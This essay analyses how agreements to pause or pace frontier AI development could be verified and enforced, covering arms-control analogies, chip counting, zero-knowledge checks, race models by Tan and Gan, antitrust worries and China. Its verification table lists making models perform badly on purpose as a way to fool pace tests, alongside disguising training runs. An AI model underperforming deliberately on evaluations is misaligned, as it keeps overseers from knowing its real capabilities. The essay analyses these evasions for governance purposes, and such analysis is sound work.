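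By a rough count that thezvi quotes, the signatories made up almost 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. xAI was notably absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request, which was easy to do because it committed neither company to any limit.

Amodei's September plan went further. Its first step was embedded evaluators, which he called the key to verifying any promise about pacing. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with governments helping where the law prevented such agreements. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that pacing would only require taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

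The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels within the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The level just below the pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In November, Amodei proposed putting speed limits into American law as well.

### Why inspection can weaken the side that allows it

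Political scientists have studied the same problem in arms control. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that an agreement needs inspection deep enough to detect cheating but not so deep that it endangers the country being inspected. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, so the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal they could trust.

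In Iraq, for example, United Nations inspectors searched for banned weapons in the 1990s, and American newspapers later reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the security services protecting Saddam Hussein. American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings in December 1998. A government with no banned weapons might still have refused such inspectors.

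An AI developer has similar reasons for caution. An inspector who learns where a data centre is and how it is protected could help a saboteur or a thief. One who learns a training method could help a competitor catch up, and the developer can't undo that disclosure the way a country can move a missile after inspectors have seen where it is. But AI secrets go out of date quickly, so a developer might agree to show an inspector last year's training records.

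### What inspectors could count

Inspectors can check some parts of AI development much more easily than others:

| What an agreement might limit | How inspectors could check | How a cheat might escape | What the developer would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Count chips, and compare sales records with visits to data centres | Smuggle chips or hide a site | The size and location of its data centres |
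| Training runs | Examine logs of what the chips did, and repeat samples of the work | Disguise training as service to customers | The model's design and the training method |
| Internal use of AI for research | Read agents' records and interview staff | Record the work under another name | Research plans and promising ideas |
| The pace of progress | Test unreleased models at regular intervals | Make the models perform badly on purpose | The strength of the next model |

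Chips are the easiest thing to verify because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a large data centre uses a great deal of electricity. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, starts with chips. Each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training could take place only in audited facilities, and both sides would make their research transparent.

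Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. The New Indian Express points out that nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its machines are training a new model or suggesting recipes to customers. This complicates verification of the kind of pause that would disrupt the public least. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue between a supporter and an opponent, proposes that both countries stop training new models while people go on using the existing ones. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from everyday use, although both run on the same machines.

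Arms-control negotiators have sometimes dealt with this difficulty by banning only what they could detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. An AI agreement could likewise begin by limiting the total number of chips, which would be fairly easy to check. But this limit would also restrict harmless uses, and it wouldn't stop a developer from switching its existing chips from serving customers to research.

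A limit on the pace of self-improvement would address Amodei's main worry more directly, but it is much harder to check. He models it on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. A satellite can count missiles, but checking Amodei's limit requires what The New Indian Express calls "a speedometer nobody has built". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

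METR estimated how much Anthropic had sped up, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, so a rival would have to take METR's conclusion on trust. Few companies would give up a lead on that basis.

### Confirming a fact without revealing the data

Cryptographers have a partial answer, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a woman with a red ball and a green ball can convince a red-green colorblind friend that the balls differ without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the balls differ, though he still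 doesn't know which one is red.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston adapted this idea to nuclear warheads in a 2014 paper in *Nature*. An inspector needs to know that a warhead is genuine but mustn't learn its design. The owner preloads neutron detectors with the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce. When neutrons pass through a genuine warhead, the two patterns add up to a uniform reading with no information about the design. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on which warhead, so the owner can't prepare a special set to hide a fake.

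An AI developer could compute a digital fingerprint of each record of its chips' work, mixing in secret random digits, and give inspectors only the fingerprints. Nobody can work out a record from its fingerprint, but the developer can't alter the record later without changing the fingerprint. Inspectors would then choose some records at random. A sealed machine on the developer's premises would repeat that work and report only whether it matched the records and stayed within the agreed limits.

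Inspectors wouldn't need to repeat much of the work. If a developer had falsified a share *f* of its records and inspectors checked *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record would be 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 1% of the records were false, inspectors who checked 300 would catch the developer about 95% of the time, whether it had a million records or a billion.

This method requires both sides to trust the sealed machine, but one might fear that it hides a transmitter and the other that its answer is rigged. Repeating a piece of training doesn't always give the same numbers, so the machine must allow small differences, which a cheater could try to exploit. A full zero-knowledge proof would avoid repeating the training, but producing one usually takes many times more computing than the training itself.

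The most serious weakness is that fingerprints cover only the chips the developer has declared. Inspectors would still have to search for hidden ones, and they would learn the location of any site they visited. These techniques can therefore protect training methods better than they can protect military sites. That makes them better suited to an agreement between companies in one country, where the government can already find the data centres.

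### Would checking only postpone the sprint?

Even reliable checks may not keep a race calm to the end. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops the argument of his earlier paper on the "suicide region", in which players deploy AGI despite expecting a loss. Two equal players compete. Deploying costs *I*, and the AGI is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the players receive a prize *V*, of which the runner-up gets a share *S*. If it isn't, both lose *D*. The expected payoffs are:

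Deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Coming second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. With *S* = 0, deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

If *I* = 10, *D* = 100, *π* = 0.5 and *V* = 60, deploying first is worth −30 and coming second is worth −50, so each player deploys even though it expects a net loss. With these values of *I*, *D* and *π*, the suicide region covers every prize between 20 and 120. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the region would extend to 220 and the players would race just as hard.

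The cancellation assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys. Verification can remove that assumption. A player who knows that its rival can't deploy for years compares the −30 it gets from deploying with the 0 it gets while nobody deploys, so it waits. Tan therefore expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of the race.

Near the end, the same monitoring tells the player who is behind that it is about to lose everything. Tan predicts that it may then rush out an unsafe system before the leader can finish. He argues this in words and doesn't derive it, and his own equations suggest that it depends on the size of the prize. Suppose the rushed system has only a 30% chance of being safe, compared with 50% for the leader's:

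| | Let the leader win | Rush to deploy first |
|---|---|---|
| Prize of 60, all to the winner | −50 | −62 |
| Prize of 120, all to the winner | −50 | −44 |
| Prize of 120, a quarter to the runner-up | −35 | −53 |

Rushing makes the catastrophe more likely, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out. With the smaller prize, the player who is behind does better to let a more careful rival win. That player rushes when the prize is larger, but giving the runner-up a quarter of the prize is enough to prevent this.

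Tan's remedy is to combine verification with a "windfall clause", a binding promise to share the gains from AGI. To remove the suicide region between equal players, the runner-up's share must be at least

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*).

This share is 45% in the first example and approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree to that. A promise to share is also least believable where it matters most, because if the first AGI gave its owner lasting power over everyone else, nobody could make the owner keep the promise. Sharing is more realistic among companies, where courts could enforce the contract and the second-best product already earns something.

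### How long could a pause last?

A pause may also become harder to police as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that are considering a joint pause. Under the pause, both would stop making AI more capable but could continue their safety research and existing AI services. Each can monitor the other at a cost. If one catches the other cheating, it restarts its own development, so the agreement doesn't need an outside enforcer. This threat works only if a country detects cheating while it still has time to respond.

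If the follower starts cheating when the pause begins, it could catch the halted leader in 12 months. But both countries keep building data centres, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more chips and catches up faster. If it starts two years into the pause, it needs only 5.7 months.

When rivals have less time to respond to cheating, they have to watch each other more closely. In an invented example, a country wants a 90% chance of catching a cheat before it is too late. If it has 12 months, its inspectors need about an 18% chance of success each month. If it has 5.7 months, they need 33%. At some point the necessary monitoring becomes a greater burden than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's main example, this happens after about a year and a half, when the time available to respond drops below 6.9 months.

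| Version of the example | How long both countries can keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also carry out matching safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They can't reach one at all |

These dates depend heavily on assumptions. Gan took the follower's delay and its 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he chose what each country stands to gain. He also separately fixed the leader's window, the time the follower would need to respond if the leader cheated and broke out, at 12 months. If that window shrank too, the agreement could end sooner. Even within the model, cooperation is possible but never certain, since both countries may race simply because each expects the other to.

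Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the harm from exposed secrets that Coe and Vaynman describe. The last row of the table suggests how much this could matter. If the secrets a country lost to inspectors were worth as much as it spent on monitoring, the total burden would double, and an agreement that looked feasible might never start. Methods that hide the underlying data could therefore determine whether countries reach a deal, as well as how long it lasts.

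In the model, growth in computing power also shortens the time to respond, which is a reason to limit that growth during a pause. Chips are also the easiest thing for inspectors to count. Plan A would need a measure of this kind, since its pause is meant to last five years, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's figures assume a different starting point and don't transfer directly, but even his most favourable version lasts barely half as long.

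Rivals of similar strength have even less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer in strength than the countries in the example, so a monthly report from an embedded evaluator might be more useful to them than a thorough annual audit. A government can also fine whichever company cheats, an advantage that countries lack.

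### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit production, and a private agreement to delay better models could look like that kind of deal. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems when he signed the July statement. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and he wants the government to permit them.

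Critics suspect that the industry's real goal is the exemption itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a classic way to raise rivals' costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the plan would favour established companies over newcomers.

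Amodei responds to the legal problem by arguing that regulating all American frontier developers would work better than a voluntary deal, because it would include those unwilling to cooperate. If Congress set a speed limit, the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves. But a limit could still keep the current ranking in place, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, and critics would have reason to ask who helped write it.

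Simple regulatory capture doesn't explain the industry's behaviour. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and xAI's parent company called Donald Trump in August and blocked a proposed self-regulating body because it would entrench the three leading laboratories. Elon Musk, who made one of those calls, endorsed Amodei's essay weeks later. The Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic in March, which a captured government would be unlikely to do.

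Companies that see each other's computing budgets and release plans can use them to fix prices or divide up customers. If an independent evaluator reported only whether each company had kept to the agreed limit, the companies would learn much less that could help them collude, and their trade secrets would be safer. Rivals already meet to set standards under the White House accord, but standards for safety controls raise fewer antitrust problems than a joint limit on progress would.

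### Would China slow down too?

The Trump administration's main objection is that China wouldn't stop. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument in September, and that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in technology.

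The objection is strongest against a pause by the United States alone, which few supporters of pacing want. In the Astral Codex Ten dialogue, the supporter keeps proposing a mutual agreement while the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. The supporter also argues that China has more reason to accept a pause because it is losing. That is plausible, but a country that is behind may also be more tempted to cheat, as in Tan's sprint.

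Even a slowdown by the United States alone might hurt it less than officials fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The estimate starts from computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that Chinese laboratories make up half of that gap through distillation. They also save money by waiting until training data gets cheaper and other companies have shown which methods work.

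ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. If the rider in front slows down, the one behind loses some of the shelter. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies only delayed releasing finished models, the true gap might not shrink at all, since Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer to copy them.

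Gan's model supports the same conclusion. In it, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. But he warns that a leader who progresses more slowly than the follower could through its own research will eventually lose the lead unless it finishes first. Some domestic safety rules could raise the risk to the world if they delayed the leader just as a follower with very capable AI was catching up. Both analyses rest on rough guesses about how much China copies, so they justify a modest slowdown better than a long one.

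Amodei wants the United States to slow down and to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions protect the lead that makes slowing down possible, but they also make the offer look like containment. The New Indian Express cites a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints. In the model, the follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. This result supports sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing, which exposes few trade secrets. The White House took a step in that direction in September, when it moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

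### Could anyone enforce a pause?

Some opponents think an agreement with China would be impossible to verify. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that AI progress doesn't give off gases that a satellite could detect, and that no inspectors could verify compliance in an authoritarian country that large. In practice, it says, a deal would slow only the United States.

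Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security company Gladstone AI and have interviewed arms-control negotiators, take AI risk far more seriously but share some of these doubts. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped.

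The Senate is a smaller obstacle than the lack of verification technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited long-range missile launchers through a 1972 interim agreement, which needed only a simple majority in each house of Congress rather than the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty needs. The lack of technology is a good reason not to rely on a pause today. The employees who signed the July statement also said this, and asked the government to help develop the missing tools.

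The Harris brothers expect a deadly accident to push Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate, and they want the means of enforcement ready before then. Tan doubts that such a warning would be enough, because the winner would still take everything. Even if the two leaders agreed in a crisis, they couldn't count chips or test a sealed machine overnight, so each would have to decide whether to stop while knowing little about what the other was still doing.
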